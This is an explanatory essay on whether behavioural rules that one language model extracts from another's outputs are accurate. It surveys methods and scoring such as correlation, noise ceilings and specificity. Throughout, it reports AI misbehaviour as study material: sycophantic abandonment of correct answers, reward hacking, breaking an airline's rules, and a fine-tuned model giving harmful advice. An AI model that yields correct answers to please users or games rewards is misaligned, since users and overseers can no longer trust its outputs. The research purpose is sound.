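# Whether behavioural axioms extracted by one language model accurately describe a different model

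## What is a behavioural axiom, and how does one model extract it from another?

Developers' tests cover only a small fraction of the settings where a language model may be used. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe their own behaviour, starts from this problem. One way to reduce it is to give a second model a sample of the first model's outputs and ask it for the general rules that the first model seems to follow. If the rules are right, people can use them to predict the first model's behaviour in untested cases.

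A behavioural axiom is a short, general statement in plain language about how a model acts, meant to predict what the model will do in new cases. A profile is the full set of axioms, or the written description, for one model. The running example is the axiom "the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects". To test it, someone asks the model which planet is the largest, waits for "Jupiter", replies "I don't think that's right", and checks whether the model stays with Jupiter.

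The term "behavioural axiom" appears to have no settled definition in the published literature. The closest is the working definition of a "behavior" in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), which builds on Fong and Vedaldi's (2017) description of an explanation as "a rule that predicts the response of a black box" to certain inputs. The paper treats a model as a function that turns an input and a source of randomness into an output. It measures a behaviour by how many bits of information it reveals about the output, a quantity called mutual information.

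On this view, a statement is worth including if it predicts the model's behaviour, whether or not it names anything inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, take the same approach to the word "belief". They infer a single number from a model's outputs, interpret it as a degree of belief, and test whether an observer who has the number can predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that talk of beliefs is useful for highly capable models. Likewise, the running example is accurate if the model tends to abandon correct answers after an objection, whether or not it is timid or eager to please. But "tends to" is vague. A model that gives way in 95 trials out of 100 plainly fits the description, but it is unclear whether one that gives way in 20 does, and any measure of accuracy has to settle that first.

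### Axioms in logic and economics, and rules that developers write

An extracted axiom is an empirical claim and can be false, so the word "axiom" suggests more certainty than is warranted. In logic, an axiom is a proposition that a theory requires to be true, according to the mathematics reference site nLab.

Decision theory also has axioms, which are constraints on choice, and researchers test language models against them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) starts from theorems showing that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some well-defined objective would rationalise it. Researchers can check whether a model satisfies these axioms from its answers to invented choice problems, without outside labels.

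The best-known of these constraints is transitivity: a chooser that prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. If its preferences run in a circle instead, a trading partner can exploit it by trading it round the circle and taking a little money each time. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested transitivity and five other conditions on twelve models. Each prompt offered investments with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to choose with a single token (a word or part of a word). The comparisons of a with b, b with c and a with c came in separate prompts, because the scores a model gives to options within one prompt always form an ordering.

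The models satisfied transitivity perfectly or almost perfectly. Their weakest results concerned how the options were presented. Moving an option to another position in the menu could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other.

Transitivity is the same for every chooser, and a model that violates it is incoherent, whereas an extracted axiom is wrong if the model acts against it. Buchanan and Foster also report something closer to a behavioural axiom: all the models they evaluated are averse to risk, to a degree that differs between developers. The researchers inferred this claim about particular models from the models' outputs, although they had decided in advance which quantity to estimate.

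Developers also write rules for their models. *SpecEval* (2025) splits developers' published guidelines into single statements, generates prompts to test each one, and uses models to judge adherence. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) audits models against the safety policies they state themselves. Both kinds of rule exist before anyone looks at the conduct in question. A developer's guidelines might require a model to stand by correct answers, while an extractor reading the same model's transcripts writes down the running example. Both could be accurate, the guidelines about what the developer requires and the axiom about what the model did in the transcripts.

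### The roles, and two questions that look alike

Several models, and sometimes people, take part in extracting and using a profile. One model can fill more than one role.

| Role | Task | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | Produces the outputs that the extractor reads | Answers quiz questions, then meets objections |
| Extractor | Reads the outputs and writes the axioms | Writes "gives up a correct answer when the user objects" |
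| Target model | Is the model that the axioms claim to describe | May be the source, its successor or another company's model |
| Predictor | Uses the profile to forecast the target's answers | Forecasts whether the target will drop "Jupiter" |
| Receiver | Gets the profile in its own prompt, to see whether it then acts like the target | May start giving way once the axiom is in its prompt |
| Judge | Decides whether an output fits an axiom | Decides whether "You may be right, it could be Saturn" counts as giving up |

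A judge model is a language model that categorises or scores an output. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* uses one only when a simple keyword check gives an ambiguous result. The judge reads the request and the response, then classifies the response as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance.

A model's name does not fully identify the target. Most deployed models work under a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, and changing it can change how the model behaves. The same study therefore used a nearly empty one ("You are a helpful assistant. Please respond to the following request.") to observe the model's baseline behaviour rather than its obedience to added rules. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a model's internal weights towards a chosen objective, can also change behaviour. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset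 levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then matched those levels closely. An axiom about the original model's attitude to risk could therefore be false of the fine-tuned version.

The question of whether axioms from one model describe "a different model" has two readings. In the first, the extractor describes a different target model from that model's own outputs. For example, Claude might read GPT-5's transcripts and write that GPT-5 gives up correct answers when users object, and the question is whether that description of GPT-5 is correct. In the second, someone applies the same description to a model whose transcripts Claude never saw, such as Grok 4. Whether it is true of Grok 4 depends on how alike GPT-5 and Grok 4 are, however carefully Claude did its work.

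An axiom's accuracy about its source model is poor evidence of its accuracy about other models, and vice versa. An axiom may describe its source correctly but be wrong about another model. If the extractor wrote down what assistants generally do and the source was an exception, the axiom would be wrong about its source but right about most other models.

*Strangers to Themselves* makes two relevant comparisons, though neither uses extracted axioms. The first tests how well a separate fixed model (Claude Sonnet 4), called the "outside analyst", can describe a target model from the target's own record. Because the analyst receives the target's name along with its history, it may also draw on anything in its training data about that model. The second comparison predicts each model's behaviour from the measured behaviour of the others, which bears on how much carries over from one model to the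 next.

### From outputs to a short list of rules

Extraction begins with a choice of prompts, which limits the axioms an extractor can find. An extractor that is given only one answer per conversation cannot find the axiom in the running example, because no user objects in those conversations.

Next the source model answers each prompt, preferably several times, since its outputs vary. A model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities; sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's notation, token *i* after text *x* has the probability

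$$P(i \mid x, \tau) = \frac{\exp(u_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j(x)/\tau)}$$

where *u* is the score and τ, the temperature, sets how widely the draws spread. Near zero the top-scoring token almost always wins, and at high temperatures the draw approaches pure chance. A single transcript in which the model abandons Jupiter could thus come from a model that does so one time in twenty, or nineteen times in twenty.

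The extractor then reads the outputs and proposes candidate rules, usually far too many. The next step is to merge near-duplicates, such as "yields under pressure" and "abandons right answers when challenged". The remaining rules are then tested against outputs, ideally on held-out prompts whose answers neither the extractor nor anyone tuning the profile has seen. The profile is a short list of the rules that pass.

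The most fully documented algorithm of this shape comes from Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model uses it to give feedback during training. Findeis and colleagues run the process backwards. Their data are pairwise preferences, that is, two texts and a label for the one that an annotator chose, and they look for the short constitution *c* that best enables a language model *M* to reproduce the labels:

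$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here *p*ₒ stands for the original preferences, *p*_M(*c*) for the preferences the model expresses when it follows the constitution, and *n* for the largest number of principles allowed. The algorithm has five steps.

1. A language model sees one pair at a time, with the label, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. By default it does this under two different prompts, one of which asks for rules that pick out bad traits, because early trials with a single prompt gave too little variety.
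2. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering method groups similar rules.
3. The algorithm draws one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining rule to every pair and votes for one text, for the other, or for "not applicable". The algorithm compares the votes with the real labels.
5. Rules that do not help go out, and so by default do rules that apply to less than 10% of the pairs. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few, five in most of the experiments.

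### Does the procedure find rules that are really there?

Nobody knows the true rules behind ordinary data, so Findeis and colleagues built three small datasets from rules they chose, with three rules per dataset and ten pairs per rule. One dataset's rules covered matters on which models should have no strong view, such as preferring cats to dogs. Another used preferences that models already share (truthful, helpful and polite answers), and the third reversed those labels. The table gives the average percentage of labels that GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced over six runs. In the "no constitution" column, the model chose the text it considered better, without any rules to follow.

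| Dataset | No constitution | Extracted constitution | Constitution without steps 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rules | 37.8 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| Rules the model shares | 100 | 92.2 | 69.4 |
| Reversed rules | 0 | 84.4 | 31.1 |

The reversed set is the most informative, because the extractor had to write down rules contrary to its own preferences, and it largely did. Equally important, the right-hand column shows that agreement fell sharply when the researchers drew axioms at random from the candidates instead of testing and filtering them. This suggests that the axioms a language model proposes after reading the data need testing and filtering before they can be treated as findings.

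These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test used the same 30 pairs as the extraction. In the neutral set, the paper lists green over blue as a rule, but the best-scoring constitution it prints favours blue. Colour accounts for ten of the 30 pairs, so if the labels favoured green, a constitution that steered the model to blue could hardly exceed 67%, yet the best run reached 96.7%. More likely, the labels favoured blue and the paper's description reversed the colours, in which case the extractor described the data correctly.

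A stricter trial used human preferences from AlpacaEval, a standard evaluation set, with 65 pairs for extraction and 65 unseen pairs for testing. With the labels reversed, GPT-4o reached 66.4% agreement using constitutions that GPT-4o had written, against 26.9% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 39.5% with the same constitutions. In a further test using only the best constitution, GPT-4o scored 70%, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku scored just under 60%. These models date from 2024 or earlier and the score levels are out of date, but the variation between models applying the same rules is a problem for any test of this design. Reconstruction scores the rules together with the model that applies them, so a low score may result from either.

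On realistic data the gain can be small. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the original algorithm on 1,000 pairs from a dataset about harmless answers and tested the result on 500 others. They added a control that the original study lacked, a constitution about irrelevant matters such as cats and dogs. The extracted constitution reproduced 60.65% of the labels and the irrelevant one 56.6%. With 500 test pairs each figure carries a sampling error of roughly two percentage points, so a gap of four is not much to build on. (On their synthetic data the gap was wide, 92% against 62.5%.)

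They attribute the problem partly to the algorithm, which filters candidate rules but never rewrites them, so a rule too closely tied to one example stays that way. One of their rules was to choose the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Their changes, which included a request for more general rules, barely affected the result on the realistic data. *Democratic ICAI*, a later extension, argues that a single pass over each pair misses much of the reasoning behind a choice, so it collects competing explanations from a debate between personas before deriving principles.

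Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that rules that reproduce the labels need not be the rules the annotators followed, and that very different constitutions can do equally well. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval with its original labels, the constitution included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which probably no annotator consciously held. In the running example, transcripts in which a model drops "Jupiter" after an objection likewise fit both the axiom and "the model revises its answer whenever the user writes a second message". Telling the two apart requires a new kind of prompt, such as a neutral follow-up.

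These rules come from preference data, so they describe which text annotators choose rather than how a model acts. The method comes closest to describing a model's behaviour in a case study of people who had preferred Mistral-7b's answers to those of other models. The extracted rules centred on concision, which indirectly describes Mistral-7b, but they were drawn from 30 pairs and tested on the same 30. To describe a model's behaviour directly, one could pair its answers with another model's answers to the same prompts and label the first model's answers as "chosen". The rules would then describe how the first model differs from that particular model.

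### Written reports on individual models

Other researchers ask an extractor to describe a model's behaviour directly in prose. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 21 prompts covering reasoning about imaginary physics, abstract reasoning, awareness of what they don't know, bias, personality, and consistency between two phrasings of the same question. A single evaluator, Claude Opus 4.1, scored each response against a rubric and gave a reason. It then wrote a behavioural report on each model from the scores, a personality type and a selection of its own reasons. The 18 models included both the evaluator and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the experimental design, analysis and drafting of the paper, under human guidance, for a conference that requires an AI as primary author.

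Some sentences in the reports work as behavioural axioms, and the study lets readers trace them to their evidence. The evidence for deference to users comes from two prompts. One asks for help with a drone flight over a flat Earth, and the other asks about the military advantages of the Eiffel Tower, supposedly built as a watchtower. A response earns two points if it corrects the false premise at once, one if it hedges, and none if it plays along. A model can earn at most four points, so its score can change only in steps of 0.25. Grok 4 scored 0.25, the lowest among the large models, which means it earned one point.

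Neither prompt has the user object to a correct answer. The report on GPT-5 nonetheless suggests that the model may have trouble "maintaining consistent positions under social pressure", which is close to the running example. This may be true, but none of the 21 prompts tests it, and the procedure has no step for checking the claim against new outputs before it goes into the report.

The report on Llama 3.1 405B contains a simpler error. Llama scored 1.00 on the deference prompts, which on this rubric means it corrected both false premises. The evaluator correctly interpreted the same score as resistance to sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) in its report on Claude Opus 4.1, but in the Llama report it described the score as "maximum sycophancy" and warned that the model may be "overly accommodating to user perspectives".

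## What would make an axiom accurate of a particular model?

The evaluator that described Llama's perfect score as "maximum sycophancy" got the direction of the behaviour wrong, and anyone who reads the rubric can see the mistake. Other faults are harder to spot. An axiom can be so vague that no output would contradict it. It can fit the transcripts the extractor read but fail on new prompts. It can hold on new prompts only because it is true of nearly every assistant. It can also identify the right situations but be badly wrong about how often the behaviour occurs in them.

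An accurate axiom therefore needs four properties. It is clear enough that a model's outputs could contradict it, it predicts new outputs, it fits its target better than it fits other models (specificity), and it states the right rate as well as the right direction. An axiom can have any one of these properties without the others, except that the last three all require the first.

### Clear enough to be wrong

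Pei and colleagues' report on GPT-5 suggested that the model may have trouble holding its position under social pressure. Because of the word "may", that claim is consistent even with a model that never gives way. An afternoon of testing could disprove a more specific axiom, such as "gives up a correct answer in more than half of the conversations where the user objects once", provided that judges agree on what counts as giving up. If one judge counts "You may be right, it could be Saturn" and another does not, they are in effect testing different axioms.

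The usual measure of agreement between two judges is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes. Suppose each judge answers yes to "gave way" for 90% of outputs. They would agree by chance on 82% of outputs, so actual agreement on 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

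*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) used kappa to filter axes of difference between two models, rather than axioms about one. Each axis has a written description of its low and high ends (formal to friendly, for instance), and two judge models decide which of two answers to the same prompt lies higher. An axis is discarded if the judges' kappa falls below 0.2, a lenient threshold. On the ten axes reported for Llama 3 70B against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The lowest value was for the use of personal pronouns, which a simple program could count, so low agreement can come from careless judges as well as from vague wording.

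### Scoring the predictions

Scoring an axiom requires turning it into numbers. The sycophancy test in *Strangers to Themselves* shows how this works for the running example. It takes its questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each subject is one condition, and its measured rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user insists on a different option. A predictor forecasts the rate for each subject.

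Write *y*ᵢ for the measured rate in condition *i*, *ŷ*ᵢ for the forecast and *C* for the number of conditions. The study's main score is the correlation between forecasts and measured rates:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation is high when the forecasts rise and fall with the measured rates, even if every forecast is far too low. A forecast that never varies has no defined correlation, and the study counts it as zero. Two further scores concern the level:

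$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i |\hat{y}_i - y_i| \qquad\qquad \text{signed bias} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)$$

The mean absolute error is the average size of the forecast errors. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias, so it measures any general tendency to forecast too high or too low.

None of these scores compares the forecast with a lazy alternative. For that, forecasters use skill, which sets the error of the axiom against the error of a constant guess:

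$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{axiom}}}{E_{\text{constant}}}$$

*E* can be any measure of error, such as the share of wrong predictions. Skill is 1 for a perfect axiom, 0 for one that does as well as the constant guess, and negative for one that does worse.

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. A target model correctly answers 100 moral questions and 100 arithmetic questions, and the user objects to every answer. The model gives way on 95 of the moral questions and 65 of the arithmetic questions, 160 in all. The table gives the scores for three axioms about this model. Correlation, the share of correct predictions and skill use the 200 individual outcomes, while the error and the bias use the two group rates.

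| Axiom (invented example) | Correlation | Predictions right | Skill | Mean absolute error | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It always gives way" | 0 (by convention) | 80% | 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| "It gives way on morals and holds firm on arithmetic" | 0.375 | 65% | −0.75 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| "It gives way on 95% of moral and 65% of arithmetic questions" | 0.375 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"It always gives way" is right 80% of the time, but anyone could match that without reading a transcript by always guessing the most common outcome. The second axiom correctly says that the model yields more readily on morals, and its correlation reflects this. But it is right only 65% of the time, because "holds firm on arithmetic" is wrong in 65 out of 100 arithmetic cases, which would badly mislead a reader who relied on the model to check sums.

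The third axiom is the best of the three, yet its skill is zero when scored on yes-or-no predictions, because the prediction is that the model gives way whether the rate is 95% or 65%. Scoring the stated probabilities by squared error takes the difference between those rates into account. The third axiom's mean squared error is 0.1375, against 0.16 for a constant forecast of 80%, which gives a skill of 0.14.

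Measures of accuracy disagree in a similar way on real data. When *Strangers to Themselves* asked models to estimate their own rates from a bare description of the situation, the mean absolute error was 0.25 and the bias was −0.19. The same models' estimates for AI agents in general had a slightly larger error (0.27) but a smaller bias (−0.07) and a higher correlation (0.16, compared with 0.04 for the self-estimates). Which set of estimates is more accurate depends on whether the user needs the level of the rates or their order.

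### The noise ceiling

If only topic and chance affect whether the invented model stands firm, the best possible correlation with single outcomes is only 0.375. Even someone who knew both rates exactly couldn't do better, because they couldn't tell which 35 arithmetic questions the model will stand firm on. The second axiom reaches this limit, called the noise ceiling, even though it is worse than a constant guess at predicting what the model does.

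Averaging over many trials raises the ceiling, because much of the chance variation cancels out. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates it by simulation. For each condition, the study takes the measured rate and the number of trials behind it, then simulates two fresh measurements of the same size. It correlates the two sets of simulated rates across conditions, repeats this 300 times and averages the results. The average is the reliability, and the ceiling is its square root:

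$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

The square root appears because both simulated measurements contain noise, while a perfect predictor's forecasts don't. If two noisy measurements correlate at 0.64, a perfect forecast would correlate with either of them at 0.80. A profile that scores 0.40 is therefore at half the maximum possible score.

The study drops a combination of model and test when its reliability is below 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation ceiling of about 0.71. It also drops combinations in which the model's behaviour never varies. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in any of 24 versions of scenarios that offer a chance to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. An axiom that these models never take harmful action in such scenarios would have zero error on this test, but its correlation would be undefined. Correlation is the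 wrong score for any axiom of the form "never" or "always", and some of the axioms that matter most for safety have that form.

### Does the axiom fit this model better than others?

Suppose a second invented model gives way on 94% of moral questions and 66% of arithmetic questions. The third axiom in the table describes this model almost as well as it describes the first, so it is accurate about both but gives almost no help in choosing between them.

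In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the earliest tests of whether a whole written profile is specific to the model it describes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a profile, or card, of each model's performance on one topic. Its summaries tended to be too general when it read all the answers at once, so the researchers had it draft from a few answers at a time and merge the drafts. Another model then received two models' cards and their answers to the same short quiz, and had to match each set of answers to a card. Random matching would succeed half the time. The test used nine models and 8,640 trials per topic.

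The researchers also ran two baselines. One replaced each card with a few sample answers. The other ignored the cards and assigned the better quiz result to the model with the better overall score.

| Topic | Cards | Sample answers | Stronger model assumed to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
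| Accepting changes to its own values | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the seven exam topics, the cards beat the second baseline by at most three percentage points. That baseline was demanding because it had access to the correct answers, but the narrow margin suggests that much of what made the cards specific was information about which model was stronger. The last two topics come from a set of questions about AI risk and are closer to behavioural axioms. On these, the cards did much better than the second baseline but much worse than the sample answers.

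Yang and colleagues suspected that the style of the sample answers revealed which model had written them, since some models habitually open with phrases such as "As an AI language model". To check, they removed the reasoning from the risk answers, leaving only the chosen option, and had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the exam answers. The success rate fell further with sample answers than with cards, and ended up higher with cards. This is decent evidence that the cards described behaviour rather than phrasing.

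The specificity score, however, depends heavily on the guesser. In a smaller trial on four exam topics, Yang and colleagues varied only the guesser. Llama 3.1 405B matched between 70% and 84% of the answers correctly, while Llama 3 8B matched between 43% and 49%, no better than chance. A low score can therefore mean that the profile is generic or that the guesser could not use it. Pairs of models with a larger gap in ability were also easier to tell apart, so a profile tested only against very different models will look more specific than it is.

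The same team recognised that a card could be specific and still describe a model poorly, for example by recording its verbal tics and nothing about its mathematics. They therefore measured what they call faithfulness using Elo ratings, which rank chess players from the results of their games. They calculated one set of ratings from the models' actual answers and another by having a judge read two cards at a time and award a win to the model that seemed better. They measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. R² was higher for the cards than for sample answers or for the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between answers.

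Faithfulness in this sense concerns the overall impression that a card gives. A card could get several details wrong and still score well if it conveyed the right level of ability, and no part of the test checks a card sentence by sentence. (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, instead check whether a receiver given a model's description of itself reproduces that model's preferences.)

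### Testing single statements

Each axis in Dunlap and colleagues' system is closer in scope to an axiom than a whole card is. GPT-4o reads batches of paired answers and proposes axes, and judges score further pairs on each axis. A simple statistical classifier uses the scores to predict which model wrote which answer, and the system then looks for new axes in the pairs it misclassified. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the classifier was right 80% of the time with the discovered axes, compared with 72% with a stock list of ten axes that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the data. The discovered axes also predicted which answer people preferred 61% of the time, about the same as the stock list.

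On mathematics problems, the classifier distinguished GPT-4o from Llama 3.1 405B 97% of the time. The clearest difference was explicit step-by-step layout, since Llama puts headings such as "Step 1" above its working. These headings make the two models easy to distinguish but provide little information about how either model reasons. The system also missed a difference that human annotators had noticed between ChatGPT and human writers, which is that ChatGPT may invent facts.

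To decide whether an axis separates two models, the system averages the judges' verdicts: +1 if the first model's answer lies higher on the axis, −1 if it lies lower, and 0 for a tie. This average combines two quantities. If *f* is the share of prompts on which the judges find a difference, and *a* is the share of those on which the difference points the expected way, then

$$\text{separability} = f\,(2a - 1)$$

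An axis that applies to one prompt in ten and is always right scores 0.10, the same as an axis that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a dependable rule about a rare situation from something that is barely a rule.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, raise this objection against a similar measure and report *f* and *a* separately, as frequency and accuracy, on 500 held-out prompts. They test statements that one model does something more than another. One of their models was a small Qwen model that safety researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to make it misbehave more widely. The statement that it gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the prompts, or about 17. This tendency is probably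 the most important fact about the model, and an average over all prompts would obscure it.

They also rate how abstract each statement is. "Produces better responses" is too broad to be useful, and a remark about how often a model types the character "|" is too narrow. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more than the stable version did, which appeared as more tables in one method's output and as more "|" characters and hyphens in another's. Neither statement included the rates. Kempf and colleagues searched the text and found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. "Uses tables more" is correct, but a reader could easily think the preview uses them most of the time.

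Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, criticise both 2024 methods for lacking rigorous statistical validation, although both scored held-out answers. Their method adds a significance test for each statement and a correction for the number of statements tested. A model is given one statement and one new answer, but not told which of two models wrote the answer, and scores how well they match. These scores give an AUC, the probability that a random answer from one model scores higher than a random answer from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The method measures the AUC both on the kind of prompt that produced the statement and on other kinds.

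To test whether the method finds real behaviours, the researchers instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one statement from prompts unrelated to the persona described it correctly. Statements that identified the persona had an average AUC of 0.96 for telling the two models apart on the kind of prompt they came from. Statements that did not identify it still averaged 0.90, because they usually described a related trait. An axiom can therefore distinguish two models without describing the right behaviour. In the running example, a model that gives way to objections may also apologise a lot, and "apologises often" could distinguish it from other models nearly as well.

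### A stable profile can still be wrong

Personality research on language models gives a good reason not to treat an extractor's profile as accurate just because it is the same on every run. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested self-descriptions rather than extracted axioms. Earlier questionnaires had failed to predict how models behave, but they used categories designed for people, such as extraversion. Contreras wrote 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times.

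The result was excellent by the usual internal standards. The answers fell into five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The items within each scale agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93), and the same five scales appeared when Contreras analysed the other half of the runs. Then 151 people rated samples of the same models' replies to ordinary requests. Across the five scales, the average correlation between a model's self-description and its human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

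Noise in the human ratings does not account for their weak match with the models' self-descriptions. The ratings were reliable enough to allow a maximum correlation of between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the scale. Guardedness had the most reliable ratings, so people could see stable differences in how cautious the models were, yet the correlation with self-described guardedness was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but the raters placed it nearly two standard deviations above average. Verbosity did best, with a correlation of 0.40, or 71% of its maximum. But with only 25 models, the interval for that correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

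An extractor that reads transcripts has evidence that a model filling in a questionnaire lacks, so its profiles may well be more accurate than questionnaire profiles. But consistency would be no better a guide to their accuracy, because an extractor that misreads a rubric the same way on every run will produce the same error each time. Even the stability that Contreras found depended on the format of the items. Ranking the models by items that asked them to choose a response to a scenario gave an order unrelated to the one from items that asked them to rate statements about themselves.

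A profile that one model writes and another approves could look considerably more accurate than people would find it. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by judge models and at 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for multiple tests), so it needs replication.

### Is the model regular enough for a short rule?

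A poor score can come from a fault in the axiom, the predictor or the judge, but it may also be that the target's behaviour follows no short rule. Smolin and Wilder offer the most direct evidence on this possibility, although their rule is a fitted equation rather than a sentence.

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions. Some requested a probability, and others asked for a decision that should depend on that probability, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. If the model acts on a degree of belief *z*, the chance that it says yes to decision *j* should follow

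$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The equation says that a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The constants α and β, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from other cases, fix the point at which the model switches from no to yes and how sharply it does so. To test the equation, they infer *z* for a new case from some of the model's answers and use it to predict the rest.

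This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or a more flexible curve, brought no detectable improvement. The predictions also stayed accurate when the equation was fitted on two areas and tested on the third. In decisions of this kind, a rule as short as "it recommends testing once its estimated probability of disease exceeds a certain level" can capture most of what a capable model does.

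Weaker models were much less predictable, and the probability at which they switched to acting often changed with the wording. Many acted only at a higher probability when the decision was framed as a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. An accurate axiom about such a model would have to mention the wording, and a profile with many such exceptions would be long.

All of these were single yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, so the results do not settle whether models are equally consistent in giving way to a user who objects. But they show one source of variation that could affect any axiom. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two copies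 of one model can therefore reach different views of the same patient, and an axiom that mentions only the model and the prompt cannot predict which view a given copy will reach.

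## How well does one model predict another, and does the target know itself better?

An extractor can write accurate axioms only if the target's past outputs help predict its future ones. Researchers can test this without axioms by showing another model how the target behaved in some situations and asking it to predict how the target behaved in others. They can also give the target the same task. If models have inside knowledge of their own tendencies, the target should predict better, and asking GPT-5 whether it abandons correct answers would make more sense than having Claude read its transcripts.

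*Strangers to Themselves* makes this comparison on a larger scale than earlier work. Its forecasts are numerical and involve no written profile. The results therefore show how much one model can learn about another from a record, but not how much of that would be lost if an extractor condensed the record into a few sentences.

### The design of the study

The study ran nine evaluations, from exam questions to long simulated jobs, on twelve model entries from six developers. Six entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning off and once with low reasoning. The main score throughout is the correlation across conditions, as in the sycophancy test.

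The forecasts came from fifteen prediction methods. In the simplest, the target reads a description of a situation and estimates in how many of 100 such cases it would take a certain action. Other methods add the target's measured rates in other conditions, add the exact test questions, or replace "you" with "capable AI agents in general". A few produce forecasts without querying the target.

With fifteen methods and nine evaluations, some striking results will turn up by luck. To guard against this, the researchers tuned each method on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the rest only once. Nine of their thirteen expectations held exactly, one held in part, and three failed.

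### How much of a model's behaviour is its own?

A forecast can show knowledge of a particular model only where that model differs from the others. The study therefore estimates how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation belongs to the individual model:

$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

Here *r*_pool is the correlation between the target's measured rates and the other models' average rates in the same conditions, and *c* is the noise ceiling. The square of a correlation is the share of variation the predictor accounts for, and dividing *r*_pool by *c* before squaring excludes variation that is only noise. If *r*_pool were 0.60 and *c* were 0.90, the average would account for 44% of the reliable variation, and the model-specific share would be the remaining 56%.

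The estimated model-specific share ranges from about 0.04 for exam performance, because models largely find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for breaking an airline's rules. Reward hacking is second lowest at about 0.10, sycophancy is in the middle, and demographic bias is at 0.76. If a model cannot predict its own exam results better than another model can, that is only weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge, since there was little specific to know. The same failure on the airline test is stronger evidence.

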